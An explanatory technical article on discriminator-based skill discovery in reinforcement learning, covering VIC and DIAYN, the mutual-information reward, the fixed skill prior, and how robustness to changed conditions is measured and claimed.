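# Rewarding agents for distinguishable behaviour: skill discovery with discriminators and its effect on policy robustness

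## Background: policies, skills and changed conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Most of its methods are designed to find one good way of doing a task. In skill discovery, the agent instead learns several behaviours, and earns reward when a classifier, called the discriminator, can tell them apart. Researchers first used this reward to find behaviours without a set task. Later they used it to find several solutions to a single task, in the hope that at least one would still work after conditions changed. Whether this hope is justified depends a good deal on what "work" and "changed" mean, and papers use both words loosely.

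### The environment and the return

The usual model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and the transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine those probabilities, regardless of earlier states and actions. For a robot, the dynamics are the physics of its motion, including mass, friction, motor strength and obstacles.

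A stock example is the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the manual page for this robot in a public library of test environments, gives the details. At every time step, which lasts 0.05 seconds of simulated time, the agent sets six torques, each between −1 and 1, at the thighs, shins and feet. It then receives 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the body, six joint angles and nine velocities. The robot's position along the track is not among them by default, which encourages policies that run the same way wherever the robot happens to be. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts from a slightly randomised posture. The reward at each step is forward speed minus a charge for effort:

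$$r = \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

Suppose the robot moves 0.25 metres in one step, which is a speed of 5 metres per second, and all six torques are 0.5. The squared torques add up to 1.5, so the penalty is 0.15 and the reward is 5 − 0.15 = 4.85. At this rate, the total reward for a whole episode would be 4,850.

Learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted version of this total, the return:

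$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) interprets $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent's effective horizon is about 100 steps, or five seconds of running for the half-cheetah.

### Policies and skills

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It is usually a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode, with probability

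$$p(\tau) = \mu(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent determines only the $\pi$ factors. The starting distribution and the dynamics are part of the environment, and if they change, the same policy will produce different movements. A network that runs well on the training track can therefore fail on another.

An ordinary policy holds one behaviour, perhaps with some randomness. To hold several, the network needs another input that selects among them. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) writes such a latent-conditioned policy as $\pi(a \mid s, z)$. The latent variable $z$ is a label that the training program draws from a known distribution at the start of each episode and keeps fixed until the episode ends. In the paper's implementation, the label comes from a finite list with equal probabilities. It has no meaning at first,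 but training can give it one, for example by making the network hop when $z=3$.

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) defines a skill as the behaviour the policy shows when $z$ stays at one value, and adds that a skill should change the state of the environment in a consistent way. A skill need not be useful, so if one value of $z$ makes the half-cheetah fall onto its back and stay there, that behaviour counts as a skill just as galloping does.

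### Entropy and mutual information

How firmly does the label control the behaviour? Information theory offers a measure. It starts from entropy, which is the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone observes it:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$$

Entropy is zero if one value is certain, and largest if all values are equally likely. With two equally likely skills and natural logarithms, which Eysenbach and colleagues use, $H(Z) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. (The unit is the nat. In base 2 the same uncertainty comes to one bit.)

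Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For skills and states it is

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

where $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the skill that remains, on average, once an observer knows the state.

Take two half-cheetah skills and an observer who sees only whether the robot is moving forwards or backwards at a given moment. Say skill 1 moves forwards 90% of the time and skill 2 only 10% of the time. On seeing forward motion the observer should put 90% on skill 1, and on seeing backward motion 90% on skill 2. Either way the remaining uncertainty is

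$$-0.9 \log 0.9 - 0.1 \log 0.1 \approx 0.325$$

so the mutual information is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$. If skill 1 always ran forwards and skill 2 always backwards, one glance would settle the matter and the mutual information would reach 0.693, its ceiling for two equally likely skills. If both skills ran forwards equally often, the glance would be worthless and the mutual information would be zero, even if one of them had a far more elegant gait. The result depends on what the observer gets to look at as well as on what the robot does.

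### Task reward and intrinsic reward

The half-cheetah's reward for speed is a task reward because a designer chose it to specify what the robot should accomplish. Task rewards are also commonly called extrinsic rewards, a term that *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses for what the agent receives from the environment at each step. The training program computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own experience, without that outside signal, for instance to encourage exploration for its own sake. Murphy notes that an intrinsic reward can help even when a task reward exists, if the task reward is so sparse that the agent seldom encounters it. The discriminator reward is intrinsic because it depends on the discriminator's confidence in the correct label and not on any task.

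Adding a second reward to a task reward may change which policy is optimal. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent trained and those in which it has to act. A perturbation is a distribution shift that an experimenter introduces to test robustness. Heavy wind, a dirty camera and a new objective are all distribution shifts, and there is no obvious reason why an agent that copes with one should cope with the others.

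Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by splitting a single step of interaction into five factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Here $o$ is the observation, meaning whatever the agent's sensors deliver about the state. A shift has occurred if the mechanism behind at least one factor is different from before. For the half-cheetah the five kinds might look like this:

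| What changes | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $p(s_0)$ | The robot begins each episode on its back |
| Observations | $p(o \mid s)$ | A faulty sensor adds noise to the joint angles |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s,o)$ | The network runs on a chip with lower numerical precision |
| Dynamics | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | The track is icy, or a motor is dead |
| Reward | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | The designer now pays for running backwards |

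A policy that improves through ordinary learning will visit different states, but this does not count as a shift here because the mechanisms that generate the interaction have not changed.

The table has no separate row for other agents. Wibowo and colleagues classify a change of teammate according to the perspective taken. To a single player, a teammate is part of the environment, so replacing the teammate looks like a change of dynamics because a different state may follow from the player's own action. When all the players' actions are considered together, the dynamics stay the same and only the teammate's policy changes. Most work on unfamiliar teammates trains one player at a time, so the single player's perspective is the natural one to use.

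Some physical changes are also harder to classify than the table suggests. Wibowo and colleagues count random noise on the executed action as a change of dynamics, because the policy chooses the same action and only its effect differs. A dead motor is a change of dynamics for the same reason. But they treat a layout that stays fixed during an episode as part of the starting state, so a wall across the track would be a starting-state shift. Kumar and colleagues, who also test with an obstacle, hold the starting distribution constant in their definitions and let only dynamics and reward vary. The disagreement is mostly about whether the description of the state includes the wall. If it does, adding the wall changes the starting state, and if it doesn't, the robot stops at a point where nothing in the state explains why, so the dynamics have changed. The second reading suits the half-cheetah,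 whose state is described by 17 numbers that contain no information about walls.

Researchers often model a family of conditions as a contextual MDP, in which an additional parameter, the context, alters the environment and stays constant through an episode. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) gives a general definition in which the context can affect the reward, the dynamics, the observations and the starting state, but its method deals with changes in dynamics, such as gravity and friction, under a constant reward. This narrowing is common, and it is legitimate as long as the claim of robustness is limited to the same kinds of change.

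Conditions may change between training and use, while the agent is still learning, or at both times. Wibowo and colleagues call the first case out-of-distribution generalisation and the second non-stationarity. Arguments for learning diverse skills mostly concern the first case, in which the agent learns its skills in one environment and then has to cope in another.

### Three measurements under one name

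If the half-cheetah has trained on a clear track and now faces a hurdle, researchers could report at least three different numbers as its robustness.

One measure is the return of a single fixed policy in the changed environment. *Explore-Go* (2024) calls this zero-shot generalisation and rules out any fine-tuning or adaptation period. A policy with a memory could still adjust to what it observes during the episode, but its parameters stay fixed and it gets only one attempt.

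Few-shot robustness is a property of a set of policies. In the protocol of Kumar and colleagues, the agent gets $K$ episodes in the changed environment. It runs each skill for one episode and from then on uses the one with the highest return. No parameters change here either. Unlike a fixed policy, the agent must be able to observe the reward in the new environment and to fail there a few times. Both conditions are easy to meet in a simulator. On a physical robot, or with an impatient human partner, the failed trials may be the protocol's biggest drawback. One episode per skill is also a noisy basis for choosing if the return depends heavily on luck.

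Return after retraining allows the most adaptation, because the agent collects experience in the new conditions and updates its parameters on it. Eysenbach and colleagues use this type of protocol for a new task, taking the skill that already earns the most task reward and training it further on that reward. Return after retraining is hard to interpret without knowing the amount of retraining, since a long enough run may bring quite different initial policies to the same return. For this reason, Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate change in performance separately from the later recovery, and record how long the recovery takes.

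Their taxonomy does not by itself distinguish a fixed policy from a few-shot set. Both face a change between training and use without updating their parameters, so both fall under out-of-distribution generalisation. But their performance can differ greatly. Suppose one half-cheetah skill bounds and another scuttles close to the ground, and one altered track has a hurdle while another has a low beam. In this invented example, the bounding skill scores 4,000 at the hurdle and 500 under the beam, and the scuttling skill scores 600 and 3,500. Someone who must use one skill on both tracks gets only 500 or 600 on the worse track. Someone who can try both skills on each track and keep the better one gets 4,000 and 3,500, even though neither skill has become more robust.

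The lowest return over a list of test environments is the worst-case performance. For a fixed policy $\pi$ it is $\min_{M'} R_{M'}(\pi)$, where $R_{M'}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in environment $M'$. For a set of policies $\Pi$, Kumar and colleagues use

$$\min_{M'} \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; R_{M'}(\pi)$$

The order of the two operations matters because the agent picks the policy that suits the environment after the environment is set. This is why the pair of skills scores 3,500, while the best single skill scores 600. The formula assumes that the agent picks correctly and doesn't account for the trials it needs to do so. The worst-case score also depends on which environments are included. If they included a track so icy that neither skill could move, the pair's score would drop to zero or below, however well the skills did on hurdles and beams.

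## The discriminator reward and what it was invented for

Researchers first rewarded agents for recognisable behaviour so that the agents would learn something before anyone set them a task. They mentioned coping with changed conditions only in passing, if at all. Eysenbach and colleagues give several reasons for training agents this way. When the task reward is sparse, an agent that moves at random may never reach the goal during training, and an agent that can already get to many different places is more likely to find it. Learned skills can also reduce the number of decisions in a long task. A half-cheetah policy sets six torques at each of 1,000 steps, whereas a higher-level policy that picks a learned skill every 50 steps would make only 20 choices per episode.

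Practising without a task reward can also help the people who train the agent. When human raters supply the reward, each rating takes time and money, while simulated practice takes little of either, so it helps if the agent learns as much as possible before rating begins. Reward functions are also hard to write, and in an unfamiliar environment a designer may not know which tasks the agent could learn. In each case, the agent first practises without a task reward, then starts from what it has learned when someone gives it a task.

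### Variational Intrinsic Control

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, asked how many different things an agent can do from the state it is in. They described its choices as options, an option $\Omega$ being a policy together with a rule for stopping. What matters about an option, in their method (VIC for short), is the final state $s_f$ in which it stops. Two options that always stop in the same place count as one, however different the routes. The quantity to maximise is the mutual information between the option and the final state, given the starting state $s_0$:

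$$I(\Omega; s_f \mid s_0) = H(\Omega \mid s_0) - H(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f)$$

Empowerment is the largest achievable value of this quantity. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reliably reach.

To compute the second term one needs the probability of each option given the final state, and nobody knows it in advance, because it depends on what all the other options do. Gregor and colleagues therefore trained a classifier $q$ to infer the option from where the agent ended up. The reward at the end of an episode is

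$$r = \log q(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f) - \log p(\Omega \mid s_0)$$

where $p$ is the prior, the distribution from which the program draws options. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) sets out the loop in pseudo-code. The program draws an option, the agent follows it until it stops, the classifier trains on the result, and the policy trains on the reward. In a last step the program raises the probability of options that earned a high reward, so the prior changes as training goes on. This last step turned out to matter a great deal.

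The method worked on a small grid, where Gregor and colleagues used 30 options and five actions, with a 20% chance at each step that the environment would push the agent in a random direction. Different options settled in different, compact patches of the grid. But the algorithm failed when they replaced its linear function with neural networks. They attributed the failure to the reward, which is noisy and keeps changing as the classifier learns. Training succeeded only when they alternated between freezing the reward while the policy learned and freezing the policy while the classifier learned. They also found that the agent explored poorly. When the agent enters a new state, the classifier has not been trained on that state and probably gives the correct option a low probability. The resulting low reward discourages the agent from going back, even though the state might have become the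 end point of a new option.

A second version of VIC avoided some of these problems by treating every choice of action as a small option. In a grid of 25 by 25 cells, divided into four rooms, it reached an empowerment of 6.0 nats, equivalent to $e^{6.0} \approx 403$ distinguishable end points. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later found that these implicit options bias the reward and prevent the method from reaching maximal empowerment. In a small pretraining test, Gregor and colleagues let an agent practise in a four-room grid, then placed a task reward in one cell. The agent learned to collect the reward significantly faster than an agent without the practice.

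One of their comparisons has some bearing on robustness. They compared options that react to the current state with options that commit to a sequence of actions in advance, in grids where environmental noise kept moving the agent. In the largest four-room grid, the reactive agent could reliably reach about 46 states and the committed one about 5. The noise was the same in training and in use, so the comparison didn't test robustness to changed conditions, but it does show that much of an agent's reliability under noise can come simply from observing its current state.

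### The DIAYN objective

Eysenbach and colleagues released *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN) in 2018 and presented it at ICLR the following year. DIAYN differs from VIC in three ways. The discriminator evaluates every state, not only the last, so the agent gets a reward at every step. The prior over skills stays fixed, and the policy gets a bonus for acting randomly. Eysenbach and colleagues credit these changes with extending the idea from grids to simulated robots.

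With $\theta$ standing for the parameters of the policy, the objective is

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = I(S;Z) + H[A \mid S] - I(A;Z \mid S)$$

The first term is high when the label controls where the agent goes. (One version of the paper misprints this term as $I(A;Z)$ in the sentence introducing it, but its equation correctly has $I(S;Z)$.) The second term is the randomness of the actions when all skills are pooled. The third term measures how much the action reveals about the skill once the state is known. It is subtracted to discourage skills that differ only in their actions. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm gripping a cup. If the cup doesn't move, an onlooker cannot tell how hard the arm is squeezing, so two skills that differ only in how hard they squeeze should not count as different.

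Both mutual-information terms expand into differences of entropies:

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = \big(H[Z] - H[Z \mid S]\big) + H[A \mid S] - \big(H[A \mid S] - H[A \mid S,Z]\big)$$

The entropy of the mixture cancels, and what remains is

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = H[Z] - H[Z \mid S] + H[A \mid S,Z]$$

This form is easier to work with. $H[Z]$ depends only on the prior and is largest when all skills are equally likely. $H[Z \mid S]$ is small when the skill can be inferred from the state. $H[A \mid S,Z]$ is large when each individual skill acts as randomly as it can. Making $H[Z \mid S]$ small conflicts with making $H[A \mid S,Z]$ large, since a skill that acts very randomly will wander into states that other skills also visit.

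The awkward term is $H[Z \mid S]$. It requires the true probability $p(z \mid s)$ of each skill given a state, and computing this exactly would mean adding up over all states and skills. DIAYN puts a learned discriminator $q_\phi(z \mid s)$ in its place, where $\phi$ stands for the discriminator's parameters. The substitution is safe in one direction. For any state, the average gap between the two log-probabilities is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative:

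$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid s)}\big[\log p(z \mid s) - \log q_\phi(z \mid s)\big] \ge 0$$

Hence

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) \;\ge\; H[A \mid S,Z] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big] \;=\; \mathcal{G}(\theta,\phi)$$

This is a variational lower bound, a computable quantity that never exceeds the one of interest. The two are equal when the discriminator's probabilities are exactly right.

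In the half-cheetah example from the background section, one skill moves forwards 90% of the time and the other 10%, and their true mutual information is 0.368. An underconfident discriminator that assigns only 60% probability to the likelier skill gives an estimate of 0.142, while an overconfident one that assigns 99% gives 0.224. On average, errors in either direction make the skills look less distinct than they are, so a bad discriminator cannot inflate the objective.

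### The reward in numbers

The part of the bound inside the expectation becomes the discriminator reward, which the agent receives instead of a task reward:

$$r_z(s) = \log q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Suppose there are four equally likely skills, so that $p(z) = 0.25$ and $-\log p(z) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The reward then depends only on how much probability the discriminator puts on the correct skill:

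| Probability on the correct skill | $\ln q$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.61 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 |

With four skills, a discriminator that has learned nothing gives each one a probability of 0.25, and the agent's reward is zero. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) states the general rule: with $N$ skills, the reward is zero for a uniform guess and $\log N$ for a perfect one. The maximum for 50 skills is therefore 3.91. The reward has no lower bound. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.001, the four-skill reward is −5.52, so being mistaken for another skill can lower the reward much more than being recognised can raise it. The reward flattens near its maximum, and raising the probability from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.11.

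Eysenbach and colleagues explain in an appendix why they keep the term $\log p(z)$, even though it is a constant here. The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ends its episode by falling over. If the discriminator assigns probability 0.9 to the correct skill throughout, the rewards add up to 1,281 over 1,000 steps, but only 12.8 if the hopper falls after ten. Without the constant, the reward at each step would be $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$. The full episode would then total −105 and the ten-step episode about −1, so the best policy would be to fall over at once. With the constant, the hopper earns more reward by staying up, provided the discriminator does better than chance.

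### The training loop

Eysenbach and colleagues train the policy and the discriminator together:

1. The program draws a label $z$ from the uniform prior and places the robot in a starting state.
2. The policy network takes in the state with $z$ appended to it, and the program samples an action from the network's output.
3. The simulator computes the next state.
4. The discriminator takes in this new state, without the label, and outputs a probability for every skill. The program looks up the probability of the correct one and computes the reward.
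5. An algorithm called soft actor-critic adjusts the policy to earn more reward.
6. Gradient descent adjusts the discriminator so that it puts more probability on $z$ in that state.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat with the same label until the episode ends, and then the program draws a new one. Nobody has to label data by hand, because the correct label is the $z$ that the program drew. Soft actor-critic also accounts for the remaining term in the bound, because it maximises the reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of the policy's actions. Eysenbach and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.1$ gave a good balance between exploring and staying recognisable.

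At the start, the skills differ only by chance. An untrained network responds a little differently to each label, so the half-cheetah might lean slightly further forward under $z = 2$. Once the discriminator learns this correlation, the policy is rewarded for leaning forward under label 2, and it leans further. The difference is then easier to detect, which raises the reward again.

The method is a cooperative game because both updates increase the same quantity, $\mathcal{G}(\theta,\phi)$, one by changing the behaviour and the other by improving the guesses. In an adversarial set-up, such as the self-play schemes that Eysenbach and colleagues contrast with their method, one side gains what the other loses, and training can cycle without making progress. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* describes the arrangement as a communication game in which the policy encodes the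 label in the states it visits and the discriminator decodes it. Decoding is easy if the skills visit states that do not overlap. *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (2021) likewise predicts that the game will favour separate sets of states for each skill.

Cooperation between the policy and the discriminator removes one source of instability, but it does not guarantee a good outcome. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence with neural networks, and note that standard reinforcement-learning methods have none either. VIC's exploration problem can also recur, because the policy and discriminator can settle on distinguishable skills that cover only a small part of the state space. The discriminator has not been trained on states outside that part, so the policy has little incentive to visit them. The bonus for random actions encourages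 exploration, but it may be too weak.

### The best solution on a grid

According to Eysenbach and colleagues, the objective has a unique optimum on small grids, in which the skills divide the cells evenly and each skill spends equal time in every cell of its share. On an 8 by 8 grid with four skills, each skill would cover its own 16 cells. The discriminator could then identify the skill from any cell, and the agent would earn the full reward of $\ln 4$ at every step.

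Mutual information alone does not single out this solution. It can also be written as

$$I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

which is the form that *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to explain DIAYN: the skills together should visit many states, and each skill by itself should visit few. For the four roaming skills this gives $\ln 64 - \ln 16 = 1.39$. Now let each skill walk to a different corner and stand there. The skills together occupy four cells and each occupies one, so the result is $\ln 4 - 0 = 1.39$ again. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) objects to mutual information on this general ground, that it can rank two sets of skills equally although one explores better.

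Action entropy breaks the tie. A skill that stands in a corner repeats one action, which has no entropy, while a skill with 16 cells to itself can move in several directions without being mistaken for a neighbour. The entropy bonus therefore favours skills that spread out until they reach one another's borders. The claim that this solution is "unique" goes further than the proof in the paper's appendix, which covers two skills, leaves out the entropy term, and shows only that the even division is an optimum.

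Skills may also share some states before reaching distinct ones. Eysenbach and colleagues placed an agent in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. In the hallway, every skill looks the same and earns little reward. But the agent maximises total reward over the episode, so it learned skills that go through the hallway and spread out in the room.

### Why the prior stays fixed

VIC learns its prior over options. If the options are already fully trained, adjusting the prior can only help. Gregor and colleagues give an example with three options, where the first always leads to one state and the other two both lead to another. If all three are equally likely, the mutual information between option and final state is 0.637 nats. If the first has probability one half and the other two share the rest, it rises to 0.693 nats, the maximum for two distinct outcomes.

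The trouble starts when they are still learning. Eysenbach and colleagues work out the best prior for a given set of skills:

$$p(z) \propto e^{\ell(z)}, \qquad \ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid z)}\big[\log q_\phi(z \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the average log-probability that the discriminator assigns to skill $z$ while the agent is performing it. Suppose there are four skills and that early in training, largely by luck, the discriminator assigns skill 1 a probability of 0.9 when the agent performs it, but assigns the other three only 0.3 each when the agent performs them. The formula then gives skill 1 a prior probability of 0.5 and the others 0.167 each, so the agent practises skill 1 three times as much as any other. The discriminator also gets more training examples of skill 1, so it favours that label in doubtful cases, and the scores of the other three fall further. The next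 update to the prior makes them even less likely. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the "Matthew Effect", a sociological term for the rich getting richer.

With a fixed uniform prior, the program samples every skill equally often, so a skill that the discriminator still confuses with others keeps getting episodes in which it can become distinct. Training a set of skills together with a higher-level controller for one task has the same problem as the learned prior, because the controller avoids the weak skills, which then never improve.

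To measure the collapse, Eysenbach and colleagues counted the effective number of skills, $e^{H[Z]}$, which equals 50 for 50 equally likely skills and falls towards 1 as the prior concentrates on a single skill. Learning the prior reduced this number about tenfold on the half-cheetah, and the same happened on two simpler control tasks. They used DIAYN with a learned prior in place of the original VIC program, so the comparison isolates the effect of learning the prior but tests VIC itself less directly.

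The fixed prior was not entirely new. Gregor and colleagues had used one in their run with 30 options, and they mention it as a possible variant. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* argues that it abandons the original reason for having options, which was to let an agent reason on several time scales. This is a fair description of the pretraining stage, in which one skill runs for the whole episode, but whether the agent can reason on several time scales later depends on what happens after pretraining.

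### What the agents learned

The simplest experiment, in which a point moves around a two-dimensional box, shows the effect of the entropy bonus. With a small $\alpha$, the skills travelled far in different directions but left much of the box unexplored. A larger $\alpha$ made each skill cover more ground. When Eysenbach and colleagues raised $\alpha$ too far, the discriminator had difficulty telling the skills apart.

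They then trained 50 skills on each of two classic control tasks, without ever giving the agent the task reward. In one, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving base, and in the other it has to rock a weak car back and forth until it can climb out of a valley. At first no skill kept the pole upright, but by the end about half did, at different positions along the track and with different rhythms. Some of the car skills also solved their task, in various ways.

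The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, flip, tiptoe and scoot along on its nose. The hopper learned to hop forwards and backwards, balance and dive. On both robots, some skill usually moved forwards fast enough to earn a high score under the standard task reward, which the agent had never received. But half-cheetah skills that ran in place or flopped on their noses scored about −100, and those that ran backwards scored far lower.

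The method worked less well on the ant, a four-legged robot that can walk in any direction on a plane. Its learned skills mostly moved it in arcs, and none made it run straight ahead. The standard ant reward includes a bonus for staying alive, so an untrained ant that does nothing scores close to 1,000, and no learned skill scored higher. The discriminator can identify a skill from an arc as well as from a straight line, so its reward does not favour the behaviour a designer will later ask for. The chance that one of the skills happens to match that behaviour shrinks as the number of possible movements grows.

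The appendix also compares DIAYN with VIME, which trains a single policy with a bonus for exploring. Eysenbach and colleagues scored both methods on running, jumping and moving away from the starting point. On each task, some DIAYN skills did well, while the VIME policy did poorly on all three. Part of DIAYN's advantage comes from having many policies to choose from.

### Fine-tuning, hurdles and waypoints

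The main pretraining test takes the best skill for a task and trains it further on the task reward. Eysenbach and colleagues compared this with training from random parameters, using the same algorithm and network size for both. On the half-cheetah and the hopper, the pretrained agent learned faster, but its final score was no higher. The comparison leaves out the time spent on pretraining. The researchers assume that practice without a task reward is plentiful enough to repeat pretraining several times and keep the best result. Someone who pays for every hour of robot time would need to include those hours.

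For longer tasks, "Diversity Is All You Need" adds a second policy, a meta-controller, which observes the state and chooses which skill to run for the next stretch of steps. It was tested on a half-cheetah that had to get over a row of hurdles and an ant that had to walk to a series of waypoints, with a reward only on reaching one. Most ordinary algorithms fail at these tasks because random torques almost never carry an ant to a waypoint, whereas a random sequence of walking skills sometimes will. Agents that used the skills learned both tasks much better than algorithms that set every torque directly. The ant improved again when the discriminator was given only the position of the ant's body, which builds in some knowledge of the task.

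### Imitating an expert

Eysenbach and colleagues also found a use for the discriminator once training is over. Given a recording of the states that an expert passes through, without the expert's actions, they look for the skill most likely to have produced it:

$$z_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_\phi(z \mid s_t)$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_T$ are the recorded states. This needs no further training. The program tries every label in the formula and then runs the policy with the winner.

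Videos on Eysenbach and colleagues' project page show a half-cheetah imitating an expert that stands on its nose, stands upright and flips onto its back. The half-cheetah fails to imitate a fourth behaviour, a handstand. The method can only choose from skills the agent already has, and it chooses the closest one even if none is close.

A larger test covered 600 imitation tasks on the pole and the car. Eysenbach and colleagues measured how far each imitation strayed from the expert's trajectory. DIAYN's imitations stayed closer than those of three weakened versions, which had a lower entropy bonus, a learned prior, or five skills instead of 50. The low-entropy version was only slightly worse. The experts were skills from another run of the same algorithm, which probably makes them easier to match than a human demonstrator would be. The discriminator's confidence in the chosen skill predicted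 how good the imitation would be, so a user could check it first and decline to run an imitation that was likely to go wrong.

### The claim about perturbations

Beyond pretraining, Eysenbach and colleagues claim in the introduction to the DIAYN paper that learning skills that are distinguishable and as random as possible makes each skill "robust to perturbations". This is presumably because training a skill to stay recognisable despite its own random actions exposes it to small disturbances.

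The main text is organised around eight questions, none of which tests this under changed dynamics. The first four concern which skills appear, how they develop during training, whether they can overlap, and how the method differs from VIC. The other four concern fine-tuning, hierarchical control, the use of prior knowledge, and imitation. Two further questions in the appendices concern the entropy bonus and exploration. Elsewhere in the paper, "robust" means that training with different random seeds produces similar skills.

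The hurdle course comes closest to a changed environment, but a new controller trains on it and is compared with other algorithms that learn the same task, so the result doesn't show how a single skill performs when its surroundings change. A direct test would keep the trained skills fixed, lower the friction or disable a motor, and compare skills trained with a high and a low entropy bonus. Eysenbach and colleagues had both kinds available, but compared them on navigation and imitation under the original physics.

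## What the discriminator is shown: states, actions or whole trajectories

The discriminator reward can be derived for inputs other than states. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) derives the same lower bound for an arbitrary variable $Y$ in place of the state, so $\log q_\phi(z \mid y) - \log p(z)$ is a usable reward for any $y$ the designer picks. This choice determines which behaviours count as different. If two half-cheetah skills run at the same speed with different gaits, a classifier that receives only the speed cannot distinguish them, but one that receives the joint angles can.

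These are the main options, where $f$ picks out some features of the state and $\tau$ is a trajectory:

| Input | Quantity maximised | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Single state | $I(S;Z)$ | $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$ at every step |
| Chosen features | $I(f(S);Z)$ | $\log q(z \mid f(s)) - \log p(z)$ at every step |
| Transition | $I(S';Z \mid S)$ | $\log q(s' \mid s,z) - \log p(s' \mid s)$ at every step |
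| Whole trajectory | $I(\tau;Z)$ | $\log q(z \mid \tau)$ once per episode |
| State and action | $I(S,A;Z)$ | gradient of $\log q(z \mid s,a)$, not a reward |

### Chosen features

Removing information from the discriminator's input cannot increase the mutual information, since $I(f(S);Z) \le I(S;Z)$, but it can improve the skills. An agent tends to make its skills distinguishable in whatever way is easiest, and a narrower input rules out irrelevant ways of doing so. This is presumably why the DIAYN ant navigated waypoints better when its discriminator received only the position of its body.

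In *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*, Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022) base the choice of features on what the user wants. Their discriminator receives these features from a short run of successive states of Solo 8, a small quadruped robot. If the features describe only the trunk, the skills will differ in how the trunk moves. Adding joint features lets the discriminator separate gaits as well. A second classifier rewards the robot for moving like the clips in a motion dataset, which contains crawling, trotting, leaping and three other movements. Li and colleagues argue that restricting the robot to movements like these allows their skills to differ in gait, whereas earlier methods mostly found different directions, speeds or positions.

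Without such a restriction, adding the joints can do harm. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained 100 skills on a simulated Unitree A1, a quadruped with 12 motors, and varied the input:

| Discriminator input | State coverage |
|---|---|
| Linear and angular velocity | 42.9% |
| Velocities and direction of gravity | 49.6% |
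| Velocities, gravity, joint positions and joint velocities | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators, one each for velocities, gravity and joints | 58.7% |

The single discriminator with the fullest input produced the fastest rise in reward and the lowest coverage. In most of the resulting skills, the robot stood still in a different pose. A hundred static poses are easy to tell apart by their joint angles, so the robot had little incentive to move.

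In the last row, each discriminator receives only its own part of the observation $o_i$, and the robot earns the average:

$$r = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \log q_i(z \mid o_i) - \log p(z)$$

With 100 equally likely skills, the maximum reward is $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. Skills that differed only in their joints could earn all of it from a single discriminator with the full input. Averaging over the three discriminators would reduce it to about 1.54, because the two that don't see the joints would do no better than chance. The average is still a lower bound on the information that the full observation gives about the label, because no part of an observation can be more informative than the whole. But to earn the full reward, skills must be distinguishable from every part of the observation. Two gaits that keep the trunk level lose reward on the gravity discriminator, however differently the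 legs move.

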